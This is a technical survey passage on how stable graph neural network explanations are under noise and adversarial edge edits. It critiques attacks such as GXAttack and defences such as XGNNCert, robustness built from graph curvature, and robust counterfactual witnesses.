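Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, compared the explanations of graphs before and after adding noise. They added noise to node features, randomly added or deleted edges, and kept only the noisy graphs whose predicted class stayed the same. They treated the top eight edges of the original explanation as ground truth and used AUROC to score the new explanation against them. They averaged the results over ten runs on BA-2Motifs and two molecular datasets, Mutagenicity and NCI1.

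GNNExplainer did worst on most of the datasets. PGExplainer was generally more stable, especially on Mutagenicity, where many molecules share structures such as carbon rings. According to Bajaj and colleagues, the two differ because GNNExplainer fits each graph separately and can overfit its noise, while PGExplainer trains one network on many graphs.

However, GNNExplainer's AUROC was already well below 1 without noise, because repeated runs gave different explanations. Only the further decline with added noise can be due to the noise, and part of that decline may be a correct response to changed messages.

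### How much GNNExplainer varies without noise

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) measured this variation directly by running GNNExplainer five times on unaltered graphs and counting the explanation edges that differed between each pair of runs. The last column below gives the share that would differ if both runs chose edges at random, estimated from the average size of the graphs.

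| Dataset | Edges per graph | Edges in the explanation | Differ between runs | Differ by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House pattern | 15.6 | 6 | 36.8% | 61% |
| Diamond pattern | 14.0 | 5 | 64.0% | 64% |
| Wheel pattern | 14.1 | 8 | 51.6% | 43% |
| Benzene | 21.8 | 6 | 72.6% | 73% |

Only the house pattern gave clearly more agreement than chance. On a fifth dataset, Fluoride-Carbonyl, 76.9% of the edges differed. A short optimisation may partly explain the disagreement. The paper lists 20 training steps and a learning rate of 0.01 for its explainers. If GNNExplainer used these settings, each mask value could move by only about 0.2 from its random start. But Di Mauro and colleagues found that more steps don't necessarily solve the problem.

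*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) found somewhat better agreement. Ten-edge explanations generated with different random seeds had a Jaccard distance of about 0.5, meaning they shared six or seven edges. A distance of 0.5 after adding noise would therefore be no evidence that the noise had any effect.

*Measuring What Matters*, the 2026 comparison of eight explainers, seems to contradict these findings. It gives GNNExplainer's edge scores a stability of 0.96 to 0.99 across repeated runs, where 1 means identical. But the measure scales each list of scores to length 1 and subtracts half the distance between the two lists from 1:

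$$1-\tfrac12\,\big\|\hat s_1-\hat s_2\big\|$$

Two lists of positive numbers score as nearly identical on this measure when all the numbers are close in value. If two runs drew every mask value at random between 0.45 and 0.55, their stability would be about 0.96, although their rankings would be unrelated. Stability can therefore be high even when many of the top edges change.

GraphMask scored 0.80 to 0.89 for edges in the same benchmark, while LRP and all the gradient methods scored exactly 1.00. Because those methods are deterministic, any change in their explanations after adding noise must come from the changed input. Noise tests of GNNExplainer and GraphMask need repeated runs on both the clean and the noisy graph, to compare the variation between the two graphs with the variation within each.

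### Noise tests from 2026

Recent tests use different kinds of noise and different scores, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2021 figures. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) is the closest in design. It measures the average change in attribution scores as input noise increases. GNNExplainer's robustness fell faster than that of the paper's own method, and its results varied more. This agrees with Bajaj and colleagues' finding, but random starts would also produce the wider variation.

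*HiSE* (2026) counts the noise features among an explainer's top 10 or 20 features, for 200 nodes in graphs with several types of node. GNNExplainer often chose more noise features than random selection, while GraphLIME chose slightly fewer. A network can learn to rely on noise, so choosing a noise feature is an error only if the network ignores that feature.

A counterfactual explanation lists edge changes that would alter the prediction. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures the overlap between the lists produced before and after noise is added. If a method returns several lists, the score uses the best-matching pair. This favours methods that return many lists, because one pair is more likely to match by chance.

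Retraining the GNN is another source of variation. *GRAFT* (2026) compared the features selected for networks trained from different random seeds. The Jaccard similarity was 0.90 for GCNs on Cora but only 0.11 for GATs on Citeseer. Selecting the most frequent features, without using the network, gave a similarity of 1.00. A noise experiment that retrains the network on noisy data would mix variation between seeds with the effect of the noise.

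## Edge changes chosen to alter the explanation

Random edits often miss the few edges that matter to a prediction, but an adversary can search for those edges and change only them. Such an attack may change both the prediction and the explanation, or only the explanation. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* describes the second kind as stealthier and offers a certified defence that guarantees a minimum overlap between the old and new explanations.

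*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a social network. A GNN flags a user as malicious, and the explanation points to the user's links with other malicious users. An adversary then links the flagged user to ordinary users. If the GNN still flags the same user, the explanation may now point to the ordinary users, and a moderator may suspect them too.

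### An attack with limited knowledge of the explainer

The adversary in this study knows the loss the explainer minimises and the edges it returned for the original graph, but not the explainer's mask values, internal parameters or training details. These limits concern only the explainer. The adversary still has to run the GNN on masked graphs to rate possible edits, and it also runs the explainer on several edited graphs before choosing one.

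The edits must meet four conditions. The original explanatory edges must stay in the graph, since deleting them would change the explanation trivially. The number of added and deleted edges is limited, the degree distribution must hardly change, and the GNN must still predict the correct class. The condition on degrees makes the edits hard to spot in a large network, but it doesn't ensure that an edited molecule is chemically possible.

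Finding the best edits exactly is too slow, so Li, Pang and colleagues propose two approximate strategies. The loss-based strategy searches for edits that strongly affect the explainer's loss. The deduction-based strategy imitates how the explainer learns its mask to find edits that would lower the mask values of the original explanatory edges.

They tested both strategies on GCNs with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, which learns a partly random attention score for each edge. The table gives the percentage of edges in the original explanation that were missing from the new one. "Chosen" refers to the deduction-based strategy, which did at least as well as the loss-based one in every case.

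| Dataset | Edges in explanation | Edit budget | GNNExplainer, random | GNNExplainer, chosen | PGExplainer, random | PGExplainer, chosen | GSAT, random | GSAT, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House pattern | 6 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 17 | 42 | 34 | 51 |
| Two communities | 28 | 10 | 17 | 30 | 11 | 25 | 14 | 46 |
| Tree with cycles | 6 | 2 | 23 | 64 | 5 | 48 | 9 | 48 |
| Amazon products | 25 | 10 | 21 | 42 | 8 | 36 | 12 | 32 |
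| MUTAG | 5 | 2 | 35 | 65 | 45 | 65 | 26 | 70 |
| Reddit-Binary | 10 | 2 | 33 | 48 | 30 | 43 | 27 | 57 |

The paper's headline figure, that two edits can change 70% of the explanation, comes from GSAT on MUTAG, where an average of 3.5 of the explanation's five edges changed. Chosen edits can have a much larger effect than random ones. With PGExplainer on the tree graph, two random edits changed 5% of the explanation, while two chosen edits changed 48%. On molecules, however, even random edits changed the explanations considerably.

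Part of the change may come from the added edges entering the explanation. If two added edges enter a five-edge explanation, they replace two of the old ones, a change of 40%. If each added edge counts once in the ranking, added edges can account for at most 40 of GSAT's 70 percentage points on MUTAG, and at least 30 points must come from original edges that moved up. On Reddit-Binary, added edges can account for at most 20 points. The same number of added edges can replace a larger share of a small explanation, which helps explain why Li, Pang and colleagues found small explanations easier to change than large ones with the same budget.

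One of their baselines shows the reordering of old edges more clearly. It deletes the edges ranked just below the explanation and adds none. If the remaining edges kept their scores, the explanation would stay the same, because the deleted edges weren't in it. Yet on MUTAG this baseline changed 42% of the edges in GNNExplainer's explanations and 56% of those in PGExplainer's, so the deletions must have changed how the explainers scored the remaining edges. Some of this is expected in a GCN, since deleting an edge changes the weights of other messages.

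Variation between runs is too small to account for these results. When Li, Pang and colleagues reran the explainers on unaltered graphs, PGExplainer and GSAT returned the same edges every time. GNNExplainer changed 2% of its edges on MUTAG and 18% on Reddit-Binary, far less than the 37% to 77% in the 2025 test. The paper lists GNNExplainer's learning process as deterministic, which may explain the difference. On Reddit-Binary, though, the 48% changed under attack should be compared with 18% for a rerun and 33% for random edits.

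### Explainers that the attack did not target

Li, Pang and colleagues then gave the edited graphs to four other explainers. Two, class activation mapping (CAM) and the squared-gradient method of Baldassarre and Azizpour, need no training. The other two were Gem and GraphSVX, which is a surrogate method that estimates Shapley values.

The edits affected all four. With two changed edges, the squared-gradient explanations lost 54% of their edges on MUTAG and 55% on Reddit-Binary, compared with 18% and 13% for random edits. The introduction to *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* states that two edits changed 50% of a surrogate method's explanation, but the only matching result, 49.7% for GraphSVX, comes from the community graph, where the default budget was ten edits. On the three datasets with a budget of two, GraphSVX's explanations changed by 26% to 37%.

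The attack also works to some extent when the adversary has to guess the explainer's loss. On MUTAG, the attack changed 43% to 49% of the edges with a generic substitute for the loss, compared with 65% to 70% with the actual loss. Across all datasets and explainers, the attack with the substitute loss did better than both simple baselines in 16 of 18 cases.

Li, Pang and colleagues take the transfer between explainers as evidence that the attack is general. One would also expect this transfer if the edits had changed the network's computation. The methods use masks, gradients and Shapley values, so they're unlikely to share one flaw, but they all explain the same GNN on the same edited graph. If a new neighbour contributes a lot to the prediction, all of them should identify it as important.

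### GXAttack and the relaxation of edge changes

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger adversary with full knowledge of the graph, the GNN and the explainer. Its attack, GXAttack, targets PGExplainer on two-layer GCNs and alters the explanation of one node at a time.

Trying every possible combination of edits is infeasible, because a graph of 299 nodes has 44,551 pairs of nodes and the adversary could add or remove an edge at each. GXAttack therefore replaces each yes-or-no decision with a number between 0 and 1, the probability of changing that pair. At a value of 0.3, a missing edge counts as 0.3 of an edge and an existing edge counts as 0.7. The output then varies smoothly with these numbers, so the adversary can improve them by following the gradient. Finally, GXAttack samples actual edits from these probabilities, within the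 budget.

The numbers are chosen to maximise

$$\sum_c P(c\mid G)\,\ln P(c\mid \hat G) \;+\; \beta\,\big(1-\cos(M,\hat M)\big)$$

where $G$ is the original graph, $\hat G$ the edited one, and $M$ and $\hat M$ are the explainer's edge masks for them. The first term rewards class probabilities close to the original ones, and the second rewards a different mask. Li, Wang and colleagues want the output to stay approximately the same, but their formal condition is that the prediction doesn't change.

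The experiments used seven synthetic graphs with planted patterns, because real graphs rarely come with a known correct explanation. Each explainer returned the top 25% of edges, and its accuracy was the Jaccard index between those edges and the planted pattern. With an average of 3.3 to 7.0 edits per node, PGExplainer's accuracy fell by 0.09 to 0.27, while at most 0.2% of nodes changed class. The next table shows accuracy before and after the attack for one typical run on four of the graphs.

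| Explainer | Syn1, 59 nodes | Syn2, 299 nodes | Syn3, 521 nodes | Syn4, 511 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer (the target) | 0.728 → 0.510 | 0.648 → 0.347 | 0.485 → 0.304 | 0.471 → 0.311 |
| GradCAM | 0.745 → 0.551 | 0.708 → 0.397 | 0.510 → 0.300 | 0.511 → 0.310 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.738 → 0.550 | 0.711 → 0.397 | 0.539 → 0.341 | 0.514 → 0.327 |
| SubgraphX | 0.113 → 0.015 | 0.532 → 0.375 | 0.296 → 0.141 | 0.417 → 0.282 |
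| Integrated gradients | 0.118 → 0.104 | 0.134 → 0.103 | 0.136 → 0.101 | 0.109 → 0.092 |
| Random edges | 0.184 → 0.146 | 0.170 → 0.096 | 0.135 → 0.102 | 0.124 → 0.090 |

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers to GradCAM (a gradient-based relative of CAM), GNNExplainer and SubgraphX. They exclude integrated gradients because it did worse than random selection even before the attack.

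The last row of the table, for an explainer that picks edges at random, weakens their conclusion. This explainer ignores the GNN, so no attack can mislead it. Yet its accuracy fell by 21% to 44% of its original value, compared with 25% to 46% for PGExplainer, GradCAM and GNNExplainer. On Syn2, it lost 44%, the same as GradCAM and GNNExplainer. Much of the measured damage therefore seems to come from the change in the graph and the way the score works, rather than from misled explainers.

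The size of the explanation may be one reason. Suppose 20 edges lie within reach of a node, six of them form the pattern, and a perfect explainer returns a quarter of the edges within reach. It returns five edges, all from the pattern, and scores 5/6, or 0.83. If new links bring the total within reach to 40, the same explainer returns ten edges, including all six from the pattern, and scores 6/10. Its accuracy has fallen by 28%, although its ranking is still perfect. The attack may also delete parts of the pattern, because GXAttack, unlike the attack by Li, Pang and colleagues, has no condition protecting them.

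The comparison with random edits is hard to interpret too. Fifteen random edits anywhere in the graph hardly affected accuracy, but most were probably too far from the explained node to matter. Sixteen random rewirings close to the node reduced accuracy much more than GXAttack did, by 0.29 to 0.60. Li, Wang and colleagues discount this result because the rewiring changed the predicted class of 16% to 27% of nodes.

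However, most nodes kept their class. On Syn2, about 80% did, and the average explanation accuracy across all nodes after rewiring was 0.045, so the nodes that kept their class averaged at most 0.056. Edits close to a node can evidently lower this score sharply even when they aren't carefully chosen, though rewiring used about three times as many edits as GXAttack and may have destroyed many of the patterns.

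### What an added edge does to the messages

An added edge brings a new message to the nodes at both ends and, in a GCN, reduces the weights of their other messages. Both studies used only GCNs, so their results combine the two effects.

The three-paper graph shows how such an attack can succeed even when the explainer makes no error. In a one-layer GCN, biology leads by 0.82, with a probability of 69%, mainly because of $u$. An adversary now links $v$ to two previously unlinked papers, $x$ with features $(4,0)$ and $y$ with features $(0,3)$. The weight of each neighbour's message falls from 0.41 to 0.32.

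| Contribution to biology's lead | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| $w$ | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| $x$ | none | 1.26 |
| $y$ | none | −0.95 |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probability rises only slightly, to 72%. An explainer that returns a single edge switches from $u$'s edge to $x$'s, so the entire explanation changes after two edits, although the original edge is still there. But the new explanation is correct, because suppressing $x$'s message would now flip the prediction to astronomy, while suppressing $u$'s would leave a tie.

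If the adversary instead links $w$ to some other paper, $w$'s contribution shrinks from −0.41 to −0.33 and $u$'s stays at 1.22, so an explainer that made the same switch and dropped $u$ would be wrong. Neither study measures what each message contributes before and after the edits, so their results don't show whether a changed explanation is correct or an error.

Li, Pang and colleagues offer some evidence that the prediction itself hardly changes. On every dataset, the average change in the probability of the most likely class was between −0.06 and +0.05. But rises and falls cancel out in these averages, so a rise of 0.2 for one node and a fall of 0.2 for another would count as no change.

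Li, Wang and colleagues hypothesise that small edits that keep the prediction are very likely to "preserve the essence of the learned predictive models". They acknowledge as a limitation that this assumes the reasons behind the prediction also stay the same, which is harder to verify for graphs than for images or text. As a partial check, they suggest comparing drawings of the graph and the explanation before and after the attack.

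Their own measurements give some reason to doubt the hypothesis. The edits are few relative to the whole graph but not relative to a node's neighbourhood. On Syn2, GXAttack made 5.6 edits per node on average, while the average node had about three neighbours. If three of those edits add neighbours to a node that had three, the increase in degree alone reduces the weight of its existing neighbours' messages by 24%.

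The predictions also changed more than the class labels show. GXAttack shifted the probability of the predicted class by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, and by 0.24 to 0.35 for nodes whose original probability was between 0.5 and 0.6. There were only two classes and almost all of these nodes kept theirs, so their probability could hardly fall by more than 0.1. For most of them, it must therefore have risen substantially, typically to about 0.8 or 0.9.

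The node that Li, Wang and colleagues chose for their drawings shows the same pattern. The probability of its predicted class rose from 0.676 to 0.844, so that class's lead in logits more than doubled, from 0.74 to 1.69. An explanation of that lead should probably change too.

The most confident nodes on Syn2 support the hypothesis better. Their predicted probability changed by only 0.003 on average, yet PGExplainer's accuracy fell from 0.546 to 0.381. However, a small change in probability can correspond to a larger change in the logits, as when going from 99.6% to 99.9% raises the logit lead from 5.5 to 6.9. Part of the fall in accuracy may also come from the scoring problem that affected the random explainer.

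GXAttack may not select edits for their effect on the explanation. Li, Wang and colleagues report nearly the same results for every value of β from 0.000001 to 10. At the lowest value, the explanation term should have almost no influence, and the other term in the printed formula is already at its maximum before any edit. The program may instead have favoured edits that raise the probability of the predicted class, which would fit the rise in confidence. The altered explanations would then be a side effect of giving the network new evidence for its prediction.

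An explanation that an outsider can redirect is a problem for anyone worried about manipulation, even if it's faithful. The remedy depends on the cause. In the social network example, links to ordinary users should normally lower the score for "malicious", and GNNExplainer tends to leave out neighbours that lower the score. If it includes them, their messages may be raising the score. If so, the GNN has a flaw that needs fixing, and an explainer trained to ignore those links would hide it.

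### Attack methods used to grade and build explanations

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-Hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, use attacks to evaluate explanations, not to change them. Their measure, OAR, keeps the explanatory subgraph fixed while the rest of the graph changes, and an explanation scores well if the prediction is hard to overturn. Altered graphs that look unlike the original data get less weight. Because the subgraph is fixed, a high OAR score doesn't mean that the explainer would return the same subgraph after an attack.

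*ATEX-CF* (2026) uses ideas from attacks to build counterfactual explanations. Counterfactual methods have mostly deleted edges, while attacks often add them, and research on attacks has produced efficient ways to choose among the many possible additions. Considering both deletions and additions gives a fuller account of what a prediction depends on. In the original three-paper graph, deleting the link to $u$ changes the prediction to astronomy, and so does adding only a link to $y$.

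## Explainers built to stay stable

Attacks such as GXAttack, by Li, Wang and colleagues, raise the question of whether an explainer can guarantee that a few changed edges won't substantially change its explanation. Three recent designs try to limit the effect of such changes. One takes votes over many altered copies of the graph, one uses the geometry of the edges, and one looks for subgraphs that remain valid explanations after any small set of edits.

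### XGNNCert and voting over parts of a graph

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* describes XGNNCert, a defence for GNNs that classify whole graphs. It guards against an adversary who adds or deletes up to $M$ edges but leaves the explanatory edges in place.

The method first assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups. A hash function, which turns the two node numbers into a fixed but random-looking number, makes the assignment. XGNNCert then builds $T$ hybrid graphs, all containing every node. The edges of hybrid graph $i$ are

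$$E_H^i = E^i \,\cup \bigcup_{j\in \mathcal{T}_i} E_C^{\,j}$$

where $E^i$ is the set of real edges in group $i$, $E_C^{\,j}$ is the set of all possible edges in group $j$, and $\mathcal{T}_i$ is a random selection of the other groups, by default 30% of them. The second part is filler, which doesn't depend on which edges the graph really has. Adding or deleting one edge therefore affects only one hybrid graph, and $M$ changes affect at most $M$ of them. Without the filler the hybrid graphs are nearly empty, and on the house-pattern dataset the share of explanatory edges that belonged to the true pattern fell from 72.5% to 5.3%.

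The GNN classifies each hybrid graph, and the most common class becomes the final prediction. A base explainer such as PGExplainer then scores the edges in the hybrid graphs assigned to that class. An edge gets one vote for each of these graphs in which its score is in the top 30%. The $k$ real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

Each edge change can take at most one vote from the leader and give at most one to a rival, so a lead of more than $2M$ votes is safe against $M$ changes. Suppose 21 of 30 hybrid graphs vote for one class and 9 for the other. The predicted class stays the same after any five changes, because the vote is then at worst 16 to 14. Suppose the explanation has three edges, with 12, 10 and 8 votes, and its strongest competitors have 3, 2 and 2. The competitors include missing edges that the adversary could add.

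| Explanatory edges sure to remain | Votes to compare | Edge changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 8 against 3 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 10 against 2 | 3 |
| 1 of 3 | 12 against 2 | 4 |

Two of the three edges remain only if the second-strongest explanatory edge stays ahead of the second-strongest competitor, because one competitor can displace only one edge.

On the house-pattern graphs, XGNNCert guarantees that at least two explanatory edges remain after an average of 6.2 changes. That is many changes for graphs averaging 15.6 edges, but two edges is a small overlap. The explanations have six edges (the paper's text gives five, its table of datasets six), and two random selections of six edges would share 2.3 on average, though without any guarantee. The guarantee also holds even if the earlier explanation was wrong. The paper calls the perturbations arbitrary, but deleting the six explanatory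 edges would leave no overlap.

The next table shows the loss in accuracy and the result of an attack that used Li, Pang and colleagues' method to change two edges. Accuracy, measured without an attack, is the share of explanatory edges that belong to the true pattern. The comparison is with *V-InFoR*, a 2023 explainer that infers a probability distribution over representations of the graph and samples from it to filter out small corruptions. The last column gives the share of edges that would differ between two random selections.

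| Dataset | Accuracy, PGExplainer alone | Accuracy, XGNNCert | Edges changed by attack, XGNNCert | Edges changed by attack, V-InFoR | Edges differing by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House pattern | 0.740 | 0.725 | 7.4% | 48.4% | 61% |
| Diamond pattern | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.0% | 73.1% | 64% |
| Wheel pattern | 0.629 | 0.571 | 4.2% | 65.4% | 43% |
| Benzene | 0.552 | 0.468 | 1.4% | 83.8% | 73% |
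| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.531 | 0.373 | 1.4% | 63.2% | 78% |

Under attack, XGNNCert's explanations hardly changed. V-InFoR's changed about as much as random selections would, and more on three datasets. But V-InFoR samples, so its explanations may differ between runs even without an attack. The paper gives no baseline for this, so the comparison may exaggerate the attack's effect on V-InFoR.

XGNNCert loses little accuracy on the synthetic graphs but 16 percentage points on Fluoride-Carbonyl. It also needs $T$ runs of the base explainer, 70 by default, although these can run in parallel. A GNN trained only on ordinary graphs misclassified 35% to 65% of the hybrid graphs at $T=30$, so the researchers trained the GNN on hybrid graphs as well. XGNNCert therefore explains a different model from the GNN trained only on ordinary graphs.

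A less obvious drawback is that the groups depend on how the nodes are numbered. Renumbering the nodes leaves the graph and an ordinary GNN's computation unchanged, yet it can change XGNNCert's explanation. Over five random numberings, the accuracy on Benzene varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.007, but the method may still have selected different edges each time.

### Why the vote does not extend to single nodes

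Explaining a prediction about one node would require every part of the graph to contain the target node and enough of its neighbourhood to classify it. According to the paper's appendix, this requirement is the obstacle, and the current parts share no nodes. In the construction as printed, however, each hybrid graph keeps all the nodes, so the target is always present but lacks its real links.

If a paper in Cora has four citation links, at most four of the 70 hybrid graphs would contain one of them as a real edge, while the filler would link the paper to about 800 others in every graph. The 70 graphs together would have some 77 million edges. Copying the target's real neighbourhood into every part would give sensible predictions, but one changed link near the target could then alter all 70 votes, and the guarantee would be lost.

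Voting can protect predictions about nodes. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proves that a target node keeps its predicted class if the adversary makes no more changes to the training graph than about half that class's lead in votes, but the theorem doesn't cover the explanation of the prediction.

### Curvature and resistance

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures*, object to retraining because it produces a different model from the one that needs explaining. They also object to combining several explanations, which can contradict one another when they come from different inputs or models. Both objections apply to XGNNCert. Their method does not change the GNN, and uses an optimisation algorithm to build two properties of edges, curvature and resistance, into an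 existing explainer.

Effective resistance treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor and measures the resistance between two nodes:

$$\omega(i,j) = (e_i-e_j)^\top L^{\dagger}\,(e_i-e_j)$$

Here $L$ is the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with the node degrees on its diagonal and −1 for every edge, and $L^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, used because $L$ has no inverse. The vector $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. An edge that is the only route between its two ends has a resistance of 1. Linking a third node to both ends adds a second route and lowers the resistance to 2/3. *The Graph Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) notes that an edge in $t$ triangles has a resistance of at most $2/(t+2)$.

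Curvature has several definitions. A common one, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, compares the neighbours of an edge's two ends:

$$\kappa(i,j) = 1 - W(\mu_i,\mu_j)$$

$W$ is the smallest average distance needed to move $i$'s neighbours onto $j$'s. In an isolated triangle, each edge has a curvature of 0.5. An edge has a curvature of −0.67 if it is the only link between two nodes that each have two other neighbours. Strongly negative values mark bottlenecks, according to *Dynamic Triangulation-Based Graph Rewiring for Graph Neural Networks* (2025). The paper describes curvature as a local measure and resistance as a global one that accounts for all paths. The two are closely related, and *Efficient Curvature-aware Graph Network* (2025) derives a curvature from effective resistance because the Ollivier–Ricci version is too slow for large graphs.

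Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that these two quantities can bound the robustness of an explanation. The connection is plausible because changing one edge alters only a small part of the messages that reach two nodes joined by many short paths, whereas a change at a bottleneck can cut off a whole region of the graph.

Tests of the method covered nine datasets and included predictions about nodes, links and whole graphs. It was more robust than the six base explainers and improved fidelity in 80% of cases. The relative gain in robustness was at most 10%, which would raise an overlap from 0.50 to 0.55. This improvement is modest, but it doesn't require replacing the GNN.

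### Robust counterfactual witnesses

The two previous methods try to keep the explainer's output the same. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, ask instead for a subgraph that remains a correct explanation. Let $M(v,G)=l$ mean that the GNN assigns node $v$ in graph $G$ to class $l$. A subgraph $G_w$ is a counterfactual witness if

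$$M(v,G_w)=l \qquad\text{and}\qquad M(v,G\setminus G_w)\neq l$$

so that it is enough for the prediction on its own and the prediction changes without it. It is a $k$-robust counterfactual witness if this stays true, and the GNN still assigns $v$ to $l$, after anyone flips up to $k$ node pairs outside $G_w$. Flipping a pair means deleting its edge or adding one where there was none.

In the three-paper graph with plain sums, the edge between $u$ and $v$ is a counterfactual witness because biology leads by 3 with this edge alone and astronomy leads by 1 without it. But the witness isn't robust to one flip. If someone links $v$ to a paper $x$ with features $(4,0)$, biology leads by 3 even without the edge to $u$, so removing the witness no longer changes the class.

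Checking a witness takes two runs of the network. Checking its robustness is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Qiu and colleagues show this by relating it to the known hard problem of choosing the $k$ new links that most increase a web page's PageRank (roughly, how often a random surfer visits it). Finding a robust witness is co-NP-hard. They give an efficient algorithm for APPNP, a GNN that averages nodes' class scores using weights derived from PageRank, provided only a few edges change at each node.

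The RoboGExp algorithm alternates between expanding the witness and checking it. It looks for the node pairs whose flipping would most reduce the predicted class's lead, adds them to the witness so that they can no longer be changed, and checks again. If this fails, it returns the whole graph, which is trivially robust because nothing remains outside it to flip.

The efficient check seems to have a gap. It accepts the witness if it finds no changes that would overturn the prediction on the full graph. The proof assumes that the rest of the graph will then also keep its different class when the witness is absent. The example with three papers shows that this doesn't follow. If $x$ is the only other paper, no single flip outside the witness turns $v$ to astronomy, so the check would accept the edge from $u$, although adding $x$ breaks the second condition. To close the gap, the check would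 also have to search for changes that restore the original class without the witness.

Qiu and colleagues compared RoboGExp with two counterfactual explainers on Citeseer. They explained 20 nodes at once and changed up to 20 edges, mainly by deleting them. The last column is the number of edits needed to turn the old explanation into the new one, divided by the size of the larger explanation.

| Explainer | Size | Class lost without the explanation | Class lost with only the explanation | Change in explanation |
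|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGExp | 66 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| CF² | 132 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| CF-GNNExp | 78 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

RoboGExp did best on every measure and took 59% of CF-GNNExp's time and 12% of CF²'s. True robust witnesses would score 1 and 0 in the two middle columns. Qiu and colleagues explain that some nodes changed class, so no useful robust witness existed for them. The network was a three-layer GCN, for which the efficient check isn't proved, and there are more than $10^{60}$ ways to delete 20 of Citeseer's 9,104 edges, which is too many to check one by one. The results therefore show that the search works well in practice, but they don't show that each explanation was guaranteed to be robust.

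The change of 0.32 is consistent with the definition, because a graph can have several valid witnesses. A new run of the algorithm can return a different witness even if the old one is still valid.

### The guarantees under rotation

Rotating two opposite messages changes no edges, so the guarantees for XGNNCert and robust witnesses don't cover it. GNN-MOExp, the search method meant for this case, has no guarantee. The bound for plain gradients in *Probing GNN Explainers* applies to features, but only those of the explained node.

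The rotation could be worse for XGNNCert than an attack on edges, because all hybrid graphs share the same node features and the rotation could affect every one of them. If a classifier of whole graphs summed the same four messages as in Liu, Chen and colleagues' example, the two messages wouldn't cancel in many of the hybrid graphs. A hybrid graph with neighbours 1 and 4 but not 2 and 3 would have a logit of 1 before the 60-degree rotation and −0.732 after it, so its vote would switch. The full graph's logit would stay at 1.8.

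Curvature and resistance depend only on the edges, so the rotation does not change them. Building them into a gradient explainer could reduce the change in its ranking, but it would do so whether or not neighbour 3 had become influential.

Reapplying the definition of a robust witness after the rotation gives a more useful answer. Suppose that only deletions are allowed and that a tie counts as a loss of the class. Before the rotation, neighbours 1 and 2 form a witness that is robust to any single deletion. Afterwards they are still a witness, but not a robust one, because deleting neighbour 4 leaves nothing to offset neighbour 3's contribution of 1.732, which then preserves the class even without neighbours 1 and 2. The smallest witness that survives any single deletion now consists of neighbours 1, 2 and 3. The explanation should therefore change, for the same reason that the signed gradients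 did. RoboGExp's check could miss this, because no single deletion overturns the prediction on the full graph.

### When an explanation is too stable

The whole graph is a robust witness for every $k$, and it would be the same explanation if the network's weights were random. Qiu and colleagues exclude it as trivial, but less obviously trivial explanations can also be stable because they don't depend on the network. XGNNCert's theorem holds for any base explainer that scores edges repeatably, including one that ranks them by node number and doesn't use the GNN.

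*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the data or the model that leave its output the same, and that one should reject a method whose invariances conflict with the task. The paper tests methods by randomising a network's weights and by training networks on randomly shuffled labels until they fit more than 95% of the training examples. A network trained on shuffled labels can only have memorised its examples, so its explanations should differ from those of a network that learned a real pattern. The evaluations of XGNNCert and RoboGExp include neither test.

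Much of XGNNCert's stability may come from ignoring the edges. A house-pattern graph has 15.6 edges on average, and each counts as a real edge in only one of the 70 hybrid graphs, so on average at least 54 of the hybrid graphs would be the same if the original graph had no edges. For Benzene, at least 48 would be. Most of the votes, both for the class and for the explanatory edges, then depend on the nodes and the filler edges. The real edges matter mainly at the end, when the method discards edges that aren't in the original graph.

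The voting classifier still reached 90.5% accuracy on the house-pattern graphs, so the node features or the number of nodes probably reveal much of the label. If so, the explanation may be faithful to the voting classifier, but that classifier makes little use of the structure the explanation highlights. Raising $T$ generally increases the certified number of changes, and it also increases the share of hybrid graphs with no real edge of their own.

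The geometric method has a milder form of the same problem, because curvature and resistance don't depend on the network's weights. The more these measures influence the explanation, the less it can respond to what the network has learned. Fidelity improved in 80% of cases, which suggests that the geometric measures usually didn't dominate, but a test with random weights would measure this directly.

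High accuracy can't replace such a test, because networks that predict as well as possible can still produce the unrelated explanations that Azzolin, Teso and colleagues describe. A more informative evaluation would report overlap both after small edits and after randomising the weights. On the house-pattern graphs, where chance overlap is 39%, an explainer with 95% overlap after small edits and 90% after randomisation would be almost useless for explaining the network. One with 80% after small edits and 40% after randomisation would be less stable, but its explanations would depend on what the network had learned.

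## How the failures compare with those on images and text

Plain gradients and integrated gradients are also used to explain networks for images and text, and those explanations can also change while the prediction stays the same. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the rotation example, point out that the geometric analysis of images treats the input as a single vector, whereas a GNN's decision about a node also depends on messages from its neighbours. (They cite the sanity-check paper for this analysis, but their description fits a different paper, discussed below.) Whether this difference matters depends on why explanations of images change.

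### Invisible changes to images

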